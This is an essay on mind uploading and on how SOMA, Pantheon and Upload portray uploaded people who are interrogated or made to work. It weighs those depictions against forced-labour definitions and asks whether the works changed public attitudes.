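# Uploaded Workers and Interrogated Simulations in SOMA, Pantheon and Upload, and Whether They Changed Public Attitudes

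## Uploaded minds, the three works and the question about public attitudes

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for making a working digital copy of a particular person's mind. A computer would run a model built from a very detailed scan of the person's brain. If it worked, the result would be an upload, a digital mind with that person's memories, habits and opinions, running on hardware that somebody owns. Nobody has made an upload, but writers and game designers have imagined many, and a recurring theme in their work is what the hardware's owner might do with them.

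In the video game *SOMA* (2015) and the television series *Upload* (2020 to 2025) and *Pantheon* (2022 to 2023), people use digital copies of other people for their own ends. Stories like these may have led the public to see digital minds as possible victims of labour abuse. No known study has measured how these three titles affected anyone's attitudes, so anyone who wants to test the idea has to break it into smaller claims and examine each one.

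### A scan leaves the person where they were

Scanning a mind would be closer to copying it than to moving it into a machine, despite what the word "upload" suggests. The scan yields data, and a program started from that data is a new mind that remembers being the old one. If the original person survives the scan, they remain in their body, and there are now two people with the same childhood memories.

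With today's methods, the original person would not survive the scan. To map a brain down to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, researchers need a dead one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. The original's death is a side effect of the microscopy. It makes uploading look like moving a mind, because only one exists before and after, but a scanner that left the brain unharmed would result in two minds, the original and the copy.

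In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that an emulation can amount to survival for the person emulated, much like waking from a coma. The comparison is harder to apply when two copies wake up. But identity matters less to the question of how people treat uploads than sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. If an upload is sentient, people can wrong it whether or not it is the same person as the original. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious. Philosophers who follow John Searle disagree, because they deny that running the right program is enough for a mind.

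An upload's position is odd mostly because the upload is a file. Its state is a long list of numbers recording how active each model neuron is and how strong each connection is. An operator who saves the list and stops the program has paused the upload, which would notice only that the clock had jumped. Loading the original scan instead of the latest save restarts the upload with no memory of anything since the scan. Loading the same file on ten machines gives ten running instances, or copies. Editing means changing some of the numbers, and it is by far the hardest of these operations because the operator would have to know which numbers store, say, a grudge, whereas copying requires no understanding of the file.

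Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right, restarting an upload so that it forgets a bad hour does not undo the experience, and running the hour again adds a second one.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

Researchers working towards mind uploading call their goal whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish sharply between simulation, which matches what a system does, and emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. People use the terms more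 loosely in ordinary speech, and the "simulated" people of science fiction are nearly always emulations in the strict sense.

Real emulation is still at the scale of insects. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain, September 2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a short companion to the full report, puts the largest volume of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at that price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion,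 and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Teams have already run networks approaching human scale on large clusters, though the neurons were very simplified and the wiring was not copied from any particular person.

In early March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A couple of days before, cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross had posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed. Millions of people saw the posts. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works in the same field, rebutted the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It said that the walking and grooming were routines already programmed into the virtual body, and that the brain model only switched them on. It also argued that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic weights is generic and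 so not an upload. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) conceded that learning and plasticity (the changing of connections with experience) were largely missing.

The same objection applies to a project that Stanford University announced in November. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The project may be useful science, but such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, and a model trained on 100 people is not an upload of any of them. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. People who express an opinion about how uploads should be treated are therefore relying on imagination, and fiction is one of the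 few sources they could have drawn on.

### The three works

*SOMA* is a survival horror game from the Swedish studio Frictional Games, directed by Thomas Grip and written by Mikael Hedberg. Frictional released it for computers and the PlayStation 4 on 22 September 2015, and versions for other consoles followed in 2017 and 2025. The game is set in 2104 in an undersea base where machines run the brain scans of dead staff. At one point the player has to question a simulated man repeatedly until he gives up a code.

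*Upload* is a comedy by Greg Daniels, who also developed the American version of *The Office*. Amazon's Prime Video streamed its four seasons from May 2020 to August 2025. Its dead characters live on as guests in a digital resort run by a company, and they or their living relatives pay for the stay.

*Pantheon* is an animated drama that Craig Silverstein adapted from short stories by Ken Liu. The streaming service AMC+ launched it in September 2022 and then dropped it. The second season came out in October 2023 on Prime Video in Australia and New Zealand. The series calls its uploads "uploaded intelligences", or UIs, and some are employees whom companies have scanned and now own.

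### Distress and labour

Discussions of such stories tend to conflate the wrong of distressing a simulated person to get information with the wrong of forcing one to work.

The broad term for both is mind crime, meaning serious wrong done to a sentient mind that exists only inside a computer. Bostrom and Shulman use it more narrowly, for the case where an AI creates sentient beings within its own thinking and abuses them. That does not happen in the three works, where the culprits are mostly humans and their companies. But they also worry about the wider case. They write that digital minds could be "imprisoned, severely mistreated, involuntarily copied, manipulated, or murdered" without anyone outside the computer seeing it, and suggest that society may need something like child protection services for them.

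The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". The European Labour Authority breaks this definition into three elements. Work or service means any kind of work in any sector, including the informal economy. The penalty can be any of a wide range of means of compulsion. Offering oneself voluntarily means giving free and informed consent to take the job and being free to leave it at any time. The convention has five exceptions, including military service, emergencies and, under certain conditions, prison labour.

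The definition fits uploads only in part. An owner who can pause, edit or delete a worker has penalties that no factory boss ever had, but consent is harder to judge. If an employee signs a contract and is then scanned, the upload remembers signing, but it is unclear whether the upload itself agreed. Freedom to leave settles most such cases, because an upload that cannot get off its owner's server does not have it. An upload that somebody has edited to love the job is a harder case. It agrees without being threatened, so under the 1930 wording its work may not count as forced labour at all. Bostrom and Shulman hold that no AI capable of informed consent should work without giving it, but they add that consent is not a reliable safeguard where someone has engineered it. The convention also protects "any person", and no court has yet had to decide whether an upload is one, so describing uploads'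 work as forced labour is either an analogy or an argument about what the law should cover.

The interrogation in *SOMA* differs from forced labour because the questioner wants information from the man and has no job for him to do. One could stretch "service" to cover this, but the objection would still be different. The questioning is wrong because it distresses and tricks him, which payment would not fix, whereas forced labour is wrong even if the worker is comfortable. A player who pities the man has therefore shown concern for a digital mind, but may not have thought about labour at all.

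### How a story could change an attitude

Media researchers have two main accounts of how this might happen, and Brewer and Cuddy apply both to uploading in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* The older one is cultivation. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in the 1970s that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as television portrays it. Later researchers narrowed the idea to genres, so that a heavy viewer of science fiction would pick up the beliefs the genre keeps repeating. The effect accumulates slowly, and any single programme contributes little.

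Narrative transportation concerns the effect of a single story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used the term for becoming mentally and emotionally absorbed in a narrative. An absorbed viewer is thought to argue back less and so accept what the story implies more easily. Transportation can also increase cultivation, because people enjoy being absorbed and return to the genre for more.

Cultivation and transportation require different evidence. If cultivation shapes attitudes, heavy viewers of science fiction should differ from light viewers, whether or not they have seen *Pantheon*. If transportation does, people who have just watched an episode should differ from people who haven't, and the most absorbed viewers should differ most. Cultivation seems to me poorly suited to a claim about three titles, because any effect would come from the whole genre.

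Neither account specifies which way attitudes would change. A story about an exploited upload might leave viewers worried for uploads, frightened of the technology, or keen to have it. Brewer and Cuddy cite the historian of science David Kirby, who found that even a horror film, *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), generated enthusiasm for virtual reality. The genre also portrays uploading both favourably and unfavourably. One episode of the anthology series *Black Mirror* reunites uploaded lovers in a pleasant afterlife, while in another a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as virtual servants. Brewer and Cuddy's own survey asked whether people supported developing the technology. That differs from moral concern, which is how much people say an entity's treatment matters for its own sake.

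### What would have to be true

For the three works to have led the public to see digital minds as possible victims of labour abuse, five things must hold:

1. The works depict labour abuse.
2. Enough people saw them.
3. The audience read them that way.
4. Attitudes changed.
5. The change would not have happened anyway.

Each of these links can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole claim would have about a 17% chance of being true.

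The size of a work's audience limits how much it can change public attitudes. If 2% of adults watched a series and it changed all of their minds, a national poll would move by two points, which is within the margin of error for a sample of a thousand. A work can matter a great deal to its fans, or to a few people who go on to write laws, without detectably changing public opinion.

The plots alone don't show how audiences interpreted the works. A viewer can follow every scene of *Upload* and come away thinking about death, class, or whether the leads will get together. Reviews and forum posts give some idea of what audiences thought, but the people who write them are hardly typical viewers.

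Other influences could also have affected public attitudes. *Black Mirror* showed its virtual servants in 2014, before any of the three works came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two seasons of *Pantheon*, and many people could then form opinions by using a talking machine themselves. Comparing viewers with non-viewers does not solve this problem, because people who already care about digital minds may be the ones who choose to watch. Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge that their own data, from a survey taken at one moment, cannot show whether viewing shaped attitudes or attitudes shaped viewing. They recommend experiments in which the researcher decides who watches what.

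## SOMA: questioning a simulated man until he gives up a code

*SOMA* is the oldest of the three works and has the least to do with employment. In the interrogation, about halfway through the game, the player has to start up a dead man's scan, let a companion lie to him, and restart the scan when he panics.

The player controls Simon Jarrett, a Toronto bookshop worker who suffers brain damage in a car crash in April 2015. He lets a researcher scan his brain and dies a month later. The scan wakes up in a patched-together body at Pathos-II, an undersea base, after a comet has wiped out life on the surface. The WAU, the artificial intelligence that maintains the base, has been trying to keep the staff alive by any means, including growing new organs for the dying and loading brain scans into robots. Simon's companion is an upload of Catherine Chun, an engineer who died a few months earlier.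 While alive, she scanned some thirty colleagues at Theta, one of the base's stations, for the ARK, a computer that would run them in a pleasant simulated world. She now wants Simon to help her launch the ARK into space.

### Getting the code from Brandon Wan

The pair need a security cipher to use the DUNBAT, a submarine docked at Theta. They pick Brandon Wan because he worked for the station's security officer and so knew the code (The Escapist, *Keep Continuity in SOMA to Finish the Theta Cipher Puzzle*). Catherine scanned him on 25 August 2103, according to *Timeline of events in SOMA* (elaine_benes, 2015), a chronology that fans compiled from the game's documents. She had scanned Alice Koster, who became his partner, the day before.

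Brandon died the following January, when monsters overran the station. *SOMA*, an annotated playthrough by davidspackage, recounts that he disabled the lift and a fire door to give his colleagues a chance to escape. Already wounded, he then killed himself to avoid capture. The scan contains none of this because it ends in August, when he was sitting in the scanning chair.

Gamepressure's walkthrough *Theta station* gives the steps in most detail. The player first restarts a router in a dark room, where a blind monster listens for footsteps. In the scan laboratory, the player looks through racks of memory chips for one that still works, plugs it in, selects "WAN, Brandon" from a list and presses Upload. The player then chooses surroundings from those on the screen, such as a beach or a ski lodge, and presses Run. Brandon wakes up there, and Catherine tries to get the cipher from him.

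Brandon panics, and the run ends without the code. Players explain the panic in different ways. Coconote's *Exploring Consciousness in Soma Game*, the transcript of a video essay, attributes it to the hint that he may no longer have a human body. TV Tropes' fan wiki page *SOMA* adds that copied minds in the game seem to overload and shut down under stress, so Brandon has to be rebooted every time someone frightens him. One commenter on *SOMA EP10* (2016), a blog post by the critic and programmer Shamus Young, blamed the lack of any transition between the scan and the simulated world. Another thought Brandon suspected the WAU of breaking into his mind to get the station's secrets.

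These explanations are broadly compatible. Brandon would have good reason to suspect a trick, because from his point of view he sat down in a laboratory and an instant later was alone on a beach, with a disembodied voice pressing him for a security code.

The player can change where Brandon wakes up and who is with him. A computer in the next room holds a third setting, a replica of the scan room, which the player copies onto a second chip. In Brandon's quarters, among his photographs and his ID card, a terminal plays a recording of Alice's voice. The recording lets Catherine impersonate Alice, who then appears as an option on the simulation computer. In Gamepressure's guide, the player tries Alice on the beach, then in the ski lodge and finally in the scan room, where Brandon gives up the cipher.

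The scan room probably works because it matches the last thing he remembers. He sat down to be scanned, the scan seems to be over, and his partner is there to talk to him. Nothing in the room suggests that he is a copy. Until its last moments, this run upsets him less than any other, but it is also the one in which Catherine deceives him most completely.

Before shutting him down, Catherine tells him that he is a simulation. Contributors to TV Tropes call this cruel and unnecessary. One of Young's commenters guessed that apologising made her feel better. The player can then use the computer to delete the crew's scans, switch the computer off, or do both.

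Nobody tortures Brandon physically at any point, and nobody puts him to work. The scene shows deception and panic during an interrogation.

### What pressing Run adds

Nothing happens to Brandon until the player presses the button, whereas a film audience would only watch Catherine question him. Most players will treat the scene like any other puzzle and try something to see what happens. A wrong guess wastes a little time, as it normally does in a puzzle, but it also frightens Brandon again.

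How often Brandon is frightened depends partly on the player. On Gamepressure's route, he goes through a few runs alone and two more with the false Alice before the one that works. The Escapist tells readers to collect both chips, the scan room and the recording before questioning him, so a player who followed its list exactly would run the simulation once. That may not be possible, because the video essay says the story cannot continue unless he is revived several times. Even so, a player who searches Brandon's room early will probably upset him less than one who doesn't know about the recording down the corridor and keeps pressing Run to see what effect the ski lodge has.

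Frictional handled a similar situation differently in a later game, *Amnesia: Rebirth* (2020). Bullet Points Monthly's *Machinery of Complicity* (2020) describes a scene in which the player can extract a substance from a captive by torture. To do this, the player must repair a machine and hold its lever in place until the victim has suffered enough. The player can instead leave the room and continue the game.

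The harm in that scene is far worse than anything that happens to Brandon, but the player is free to refuse it. Neither *SOMA* guide gives a way past the cipher without questioning Brandon, so a player can refuse only by stopping play. Bullet Points Monthly notes how hard it is to give players enough freedom to feel responsible for what their character does. The Brandon scene gives them only some of that freedom, since a player can fairly say that the game required the interrogation but not every failed run.

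### What Frictional said about its moral choices

The studio wanted players to feel responsible from early on. Almost two years before release, Frictional Games (2013) listed "The player is in charge" among its design principles, explaining that a setting stops feeling real if the player never has to make decisions in it.

PlayStation Blog's *Soma Brings Chilling Sci-fi to PS4 Today*, which one of Frictional's founders wrote for launch day, describes the original idea as a game that lets people take part in philosophical thought experiments, especially about consciousness. One breakthrough during development was building a difficult choice into each major puzzle. The team had tried this in *Justine*, a free add-on to its earlier game *Amnesia*, and found that it made the puzzles more sinister and more like part of the story.

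The Brandon puzzle follows that recipe only loosely. The player must get the code, and the explicit choice, whether to delete the scans, comes after Brandon has given it up.

Thomas Grip, the game's director, told Game Developer that the choices were meant to make players stop and think, not to produce a branching story. He believes "a sort of defense mechanism" makes people move on quickly from anything troubling, and he wanted to prevent that. He also said that hurting a person is wrong because the person has a bad experience, while denting a metal can doesn't wrong it. If a robot cries out, the player has to decide whether it is more like the person or the can.

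An earlier Frictional post on PlayStation Blog, *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* (2015), introduced this difficulty as the problem of other minds. We know our own experiences directly but have to infer everyone else's. Brandon talks and panics like a frightened man, and such behavior is most of the evidence we ever have that another person is frightened. He lacks a living brain and body, and players will disagree about how much that matters.

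Video Highlight's *SOMA*, a machine-made summary of a talk that Grip gave in 2016, lists Stanley Milgram's study of obedience among his inspirations. In that study, an experimenter told volunteers to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The Brandon scene is similar in that the player sits at a console and somebody who seems to know better wants the procedure to continue, while a man at the other end gets more and more upset. However, the summary's own examples come from other scenes, including one where the player can leave a dying woman alive or kill her out of mercy. A machine-made summary is also weak evidence of what Grip said.

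Frictional also avoided telling players what to conclude. Ian Thomas, who worked on the game's scripting and level design, advised designers in the studio's *Q&A with Frictional writer Ian Thomas* to ask a moral question and leave the answer to the player. Young praised the result in The Escapist column *SOMA is Something Unique in Gaming*. He wrote that the game keeps no score of good or evil deeds, and that Simon is so slow to grasp what is going on that he never states an opinion the player might feel obliged to share.

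This restraint probably makes for a better game, but it also makes the game's influence harder to predict. A player who decides Brandon was a person has understood the scene as well as one who decides he was a recording. Grip and Thomas discuss consciousness, fear and identity at length in these pieces, but not labour.

### Shamus Young's defence

Young finds the scene ethically tricky but sides with Simon and Catherine. In *SOMA EP10* he describes their actions as "slightly upsetting someone for twenty seconds for our own survival". He adds that Brandon will not remember being upset, and that physical pain might have changed his mind. He also thinks a man who had grown up around such technology should have coped better, though he admits this could be unfair.

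Young says he "shrugged it off during the game", which is very close to the reaction Grip hoped to prevent. But he later worked out reasons, and most of them deserve a proper answer.

The complaint about Brandon's nerves is the weakest. Crude brain scanning existed in Simon's day, but according to the fans' chronology, Catherine first successfully tested the method she used for the ARK on 22 June 2103, nine weeks before Brandon's scan. He may well have known in theory that a copy of him would wake up somewhere, but that would have done little to prepare him for being the copy, particularly if he expected the ARK and was interrogated instead.

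Young is right that the absence of physical pain matters. Being confused and afraid for a short time is much less bad than being tortured, and people who call the scene torture are exaggerating. But "slightly upsetting" may be an understatement. If TV Tropes is right that stress shuts these minds down, Brandon's fear is strong enough to stop the program.

A player who runs Brandon fifty times has also harmed nobody, because Brandon is a fictional character voiced by an actor. Shamus Young writes in an earlier post, *SOMA EP8* (2016), that he loves science fiction because it lets people play with such ideas "where nobody dies if we're 'wrong'". Bostrom and Shulman would partly agree. They think it permissible for well-off digital actors to play characters who suffer, and they suggest that systems which mimic suffering without any capacity for welfare could be acceptable too. They add that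 someone might still object to the appearance of deliberate cruelty on grounds of dignity or symbolism. Simon and Catherine cannot use this defence inside the story, because they are copies too, and if Brandon's fear is not real then neither is theirs.

### Whether forgotten runs add up

Young does not say whether his 20 seconds covers a single run or the whole episode. A player on Gamepressure's route could easily reach five runs. If Brandon panics for 20 seconds in each, that makes 100 seconds across the episode but only 20 in any one run.

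| How to count | Distress from five runs |
|---|---|
| Runs add up | 5 × 20 = 100 seconds |
| Only what one copy lives through counts | no more than 20 seconds |

The first row follows from Bostrom and Shulman's view that running a program a second time doubles the amount of experience. They add that the extra experience feels exactly the same as the first.

Someone who prefers the second row can reply that nobody in the story lives through 100 seconds of panic. Each Brandon wakes with no memory of anything after August 2103 and is frightened for 20 seconds before his run ends. Earlier runs don't make later ones worse, because he knows nothing about them.

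That last part is true, but the view has an odd consequence. If only the worst single run counts, Catherine could question him a thousand times, causing 20,000 seconds or about five and a half hours of panic, and do nothing worse than if she had stopped after one. Few people would accept this about a thousand strangers, because frightening all of them is clearly worse than frightening one, even if they never meet.

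The later runs still do harm, even though each one starts the same man from the same moment. Either he is one man who has been frightened a thousand times and has forgotten it, or each run creates a different man and there have been a thousand victims.

A better reply is that an exact repeat adds nothing, just as printing a second copy of a novel does not add a second story. Some people find this convincing about identical computations, and it contradicts Bostrom and Shulman. But it does little to defend Catherine, because Brandon's experiences differ almost from the start of each run. He is on a beach in one and at a ski lodge in another, sometimes with Alice and sometimes without her. Only a player who pressed Run again without changing anything would come close to an exact repeat.

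Forgetting also spares Brandon the aftermath, so he has no nightmares and does not dread the next session. This is a reason to think that five short runs may be less bad than leaving one copy to panic for 100 seconds while the fear builds. Bostrom and Shulman treat the intensity of an experience separately from its quantity, so their principle does not settle this. Still, forgetting does not undo the distress of each run, just as a patient who was in agony during an operation still suffered even if a drug later erased the memory.

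Catherine also depends on the man's forgetting to deceive him, although Young offers it as a point in her favour. If he remembered the beach, he would be on his guard at the ski lodge, and by the time "Alice" turned up in the scan room he would probably not believe in her. Because he remembers nothing, Catherine can try one lie after another without making him suspicious.

Still, if the code really were the only way to save dozens of people, most of us would think it worth frightening one man for 100 seconds. Adding up the runs shows that Simon and Catherine need a good reason for doing this, not that they were wrong to do it, and the only reason available is survival.

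### Whether they needed the code

The code does not help Simon and Catherine. According to davidspackage, a leak had let the WAU take control of the DUNBAT, a submarine, in January, and the security officer had quarantined it. The WAU later loaded one of Catherine's crew scans into the submarine. Simon eventually takes a lift down to the ARK from another station, after Catherine has copied him into a different body.

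It would be unfair to blame them for this if they had no way of knowing. People in emergencies have to act on what they know, and it was sensible to want a submarine.

Calling it "our own survival" overstates the benefit, because the ARK can carry only copies. When it launches at the end of the game, a new Simon wakes up on board, and the Simon whom the player has been controlling stays behind on the sea floor. The code might have saved the people on the ARK, who presumably include another copy of Brandon, since Catherine scanned him for that purpose. The Brandon who panicked on the beach gets nothing from that copy's survival, though he may still have wanted the mission to succeed.

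Bostrom and Shulman, discussing suffering and entertainment, suggest that limited harm to a computer character with the moral status of a human might be justified if it would be permissible to treat a human the same way in similar circumstances. If a living guard were the only person who knew the code to a lifeboat, and were too frightened to give it to strangers, many people would allow a brief lie to get it out of him, perhaps even a cruel one such as impersonating his partner. Fewer would accept drugging him after every failed attempt so that he never caught on. Brandon's treatment is closer to the drugging than to the lie.

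They also warn that such exceptions may be harder to justify with digital minds, because it may be easier to get what one needs from them without causing suffering. Some of Brandon's distress was avoidable. The recording of Alice was in his room all along, and Catherine could have looked for material like that before waking him. Telling him the truth at the end didn't help anyone survive, though it may have eased her conscience.

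Young's defence therefore partly succeeds. The danger could excuse one short deception, but not careless repetition, and it cannot excuse the confession at all.

### What the scanned staff agreed to

Brandon agreed to be scanned so that a copy of him could live on the ARK, but Catherine used the scan to get the station's secrets. A patient who gives blood for a test has not agreed to let the laboratory sell it, and the same reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a copy of a person, which can be frightened.

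Simon's case is similar. *SOMA and I* (2018), a Blog of the APA post by a writer who studies the philosophy of mind, points out that Simon agreed to a scan so that researchers could quickly test cures on it, apparently without thinking about the copy. By the fans' chronology, he later allowed the researcher to keep the scan for future work. He died within weeks of the scan, and nobody had asked for the consent of the copy who woke up at the bottom of the sea.

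Even those who volunteered for the ARK may not have understood what they were agreeing to. Mark Sarang, an analyst at Theta, persuaded several colleagues of the mistaken idea that a person who died straight after the scan would carry on living as the copy. The chronology lists seven people, including Sarang, who killed themselves after being scanned.

Other staff never agreed to be scanned. The WAU apparently scanned Carl Semken while he was using one of the base's pilot seats, which let a person steer a robot by thought. He complained of nausea afterwards. A robot in the manufacturing plant later ran his scan. Robin Bass volunteered to be scanned for the ARK, but the WAU put her copy into a maintenance robot outside Theta.

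These robots are the closest the game comes to uploaded workers. The Coconote essay interprets some of them as minds altered so that they never reflect on themselves and do only "meaningless labor". But the WAU is trying to preserve human life, however badly it understands the task, and it makes no profit from the people it copies, so *SOMA* has no obvious employer.

The WAU's habits matter to the player's choice after Brandon's questioning. If the player leaves the scans in place, somebody could start them again, for another interrogation or to run another robot. Deleting them prevents that, but it also means that the people in those files will never wake up again unless a copy of them is on the ARK.

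## Pantheon: companies that own uploaded employees

The uploads in *Pantheon*, unlike those in *SOMA*, have employers. Logorhythms, an American technology company, and its Indian rival Alliance Telecom scan skilled people and put the uploads to work. Alliance kidnaps Vinod Chanda, David Kim agrees to a scan while he is dying, and Laurie Lowell undergoes the procedure after a car crash. All three end up confined to company servers.

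### Vinod Chanda's twelve days

Chanda is an engineer at Alliance. After he meets a competitor, his boss, Ajit Prasad, arranges his kidnapping. According to Ready Steady Cut's *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 2 Recap* (2022), Prasad calls Chanda a traitor, and lasers then take his brain apart while he is still conscious. Chanda had at most tried to change jobs, though accounts of the episode differ on whether he had signed with the competitor or only talked to it.

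The uploaded employee wakes at his desk, unaware that he has died. The Review Geek's *Reign of Winter*, a recap of the third episode, describes him working in an endless loop, spurred on by a call from his mother. He writes 80 pages in 12 seconds, which he experiences as 12 days.

If a day passes for Chanda in every second outside, he is running 86,400 times faster than the people watching him. At that speed, he would live through almost 79 years in one eight-hour shift. Yet he writes fewer than seven pages a day, which a diligent engineer could manage in an ordinary body. Alliance gets many more days of work out of him without making him any more skilled. Ten minutes on the phone for Chanda would last about seven thousandths of a second for his mother, so her voice is presumably part of the program.

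According to PRADT's *PANTHEON*, the loop erases his memory every day. If so, each of the 12 days was his first.

Telltale TV's *Pantheon Season 1 Episode 3 Review* (2022) says the loop "feels just as violent" as the surgery. It is a different kind of violence, though, because an ordinary day in the loop doesn't seem to hurt Chanda, who is busy, hears from his mother, and believes he is at work as usual. By contrast, nobody made Brandon Wan work in *SOMA*, but every run frightened him.

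A ghostly figure comes through the wall, takes hold of Chanda and turns him towards a monitor playing footage of his own brain surgery. Prasad had tried the procedure on others before him, and these earlier victims help Chanda recover his memories and teach him what an upload can do, which allows him to escape without Prasad noticing.

### David Kim and Laurie Lowell

Kim, a programmer at Logorhythms, falls terminally ill at 43. According to PopMatters' *Pantheon’s House of High-Tech Mirrors*, he agrees to a secret experiment to transfer his mind to the company's computers, and his upload continues to serve the company after his death.

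At first, Kim's upload works for Logorhythms without knowing that he had a family. As Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet* explains, Logorhythms and its competitors begin by activating only the analytical parts of their uploads' minds, and they routinely wipe the uploads' memories. Chanda must have kept more than the analytical parts, since he works harder for his mother. Logorhythms then discovers that an upload gets more done with the other parts restored, including those for emotional ties. Once restored, Kim breaks into the phones and laptops of his wife and his daughter, Maddie, who starts getting messages written in emojis.

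Silverstein told Freethink that the idea came from a study of chess masters. The researchers had expected only the analytical parts of the brain to be active during play, but found that the emotional centres were active too.

The company's best defence covers only the first period, when the upload did nothing but analysis. If that program had no good or bad experiences, running it wronged nobody inside the machine, though Kim's wife could still object to what the company told her. The defence no longer applied once Logorhythms restored Kim's emotions, and with them his capacity to suffer, to get more work out of him.

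Lowell's case is mainly about who owns her. She was an investment manager on Wall Street and becomes the first successful upload. By the time the audience learns who she is, she has already broken out and is flooding the Logorhythms network with traffic.

### Why they cannot simply leave

The scanner in *Pantheon* destroys the brain as it reads it. Kim and Lowell were already close to death, so they lost less by being scanned than Chanda, who was healthy. But unlike someone who quits an ordinary job, none of the three has a body to go back to, and they can live only on hardware that somebody else owns.

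Logorhythms also claims to own the uploads themselves. PRADT notes that the company keeps ownership of Kim's and Lowell's source code and regards the two of them as intellectual property. The claim has a reasonable starting point, because employers commonly own the designs and programs their staff produce. They do not usually own the general skill an employee takes to the next job, and nobody thinks they own an employee's memory of his wedding. A scan puts all of this in one file, so by calling the file code, Logorhythms takes ownership of the employee's skills and memories as well as his designs.

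In the second episode, Maddie shuts down Logorhythms' systems, which costs the company millions every second, and demands her father. Julius Pope, the chief executive, hands over one running instance of him, but the company keeps another copy. In the second season, Maddie's friend Caspian tests a treatment on that copy, and the company deletes the copy once the treatment has worked.

Even the copy she takes home isn't free at first, because the virtual cage that held him is part of his data. He gets out only after Lowell trains him to use his new abilities.

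The companies also control what their captives see. Alliance does this to Chanda with software, and Logorhythms does something similar to Caspian, a living human. He is a clone of the company's dead founder, Stephen Holstrom, and Logorhythms is raising him to repair a flaw in its uploads. Two of its agents pose as his parents, and an actress poses as his girlfriend. Deceiving Caspian has taken 17 years and a paid staff, whereas Alliance only has to restart a program to deceive Chanda.

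Logorhythms tells Kim's wife Ellen and Lowell's husband Cody that the uploads failed. The Observer's *‘Pantheon’*, a student newspaper review, also mentions that many of the uploads' relatives believe they are dead. The lie matters because relatives are the people most likely to ask to speak to an upload or hire a lawyer. Ellen asks the company to destroy her husband's data, but it refuses. When the two families learn the truth, they hack the company, buy servers for the uploads and hide them in a basement.

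### What a worker loses with each reset

In *SOMA*, Catherine could try one lie after another on Brandon because he forgot each attempt. Alliance relies on the same kind of forgetting to make Chanda work, and it is more effective than locking him up would be.

A grievance usually builds over time. An employee kept late at the office for the fiftieth time sees a reason to complain only if he remembers the other forty-nine. Chanda can't notice that he has gone years without a holiday, and if he gets suspicious, the next reset erases the suspicion.

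Chanda is in an even worse position to bargain. Workers have some power over an employer because it loses money when they stop working. At Chanda's speed, a strike that lasts a month for him delays Alliance by 30 seconds. The technicians don't even have to wait that long, because they can restart him from the morning, before he decided to strike. They also remember every run, so if a call from his mother produces more pages than a reprimand, they can keep the call and drop the reprimand. Chanda remembers none of the runs, so every tactic is new to him.

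To leave, Chanda has to realize that he is a prisoner and then learn how the prison works, and few people could do both in a day. The earlier victims are important to the plot because they preserve the knowledge of what management did before he arrived, roughly as an older colleague or a union's records do in a factory. A real employer can keep its workers partly ignorant of its past by replacing them often, but the people who leave still remember what happened, and some of them talk about it.

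Erasing memory also hurts the company, because a worker who forgets can't learn. On the twelfth day, Chanda knows his project no better than on the first. Alliance must either restrict him to tasks that fit inside one loop or give him notes from days he does not recall, which might make him wonder who wrote them. An employer who wanted an upload's judgement to improve over the years would have to let it remember, and then it could object. Logorhythms faces a similar problem when it restores Kim's emotions.

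Blocking a memory is not always abuse. In the second season, an Israeli intelligence agent named Yair Gispan chose to seal off his traumatic memories when he was uploaded. This may be technically similar to what Alliance does to Chanda to keep him working, but Yair did it for himself.

### Checking the three against the forced labour indicators

The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes a booklet of eleven common indicators of forced labour, drawn from its casework. In the table, "yes" means the plot clearly shows the indicator, and "probably" means it follows from how the company generally treats its uploads. The last three rows list means of control that no employer of human beings has.

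| Indicator | Chanda | Kim | Lowell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Restriction of movement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical or sexual violence | Yes | No | No |
| Intimidation and threats | No | No | No |
| Retention of identity documents | No | No | No |
| Withholding of wages | Partly | Partly | Partly |
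| Debt bondage | No | No | No |
| Abusive working and living conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive overtime | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| *No human equivalent:* memory erasure | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| *No human equivalent:* parts of the mind switched off | No | Yes | Probably |
| *No human equivalent:* company keeps the code after the worker has gone | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

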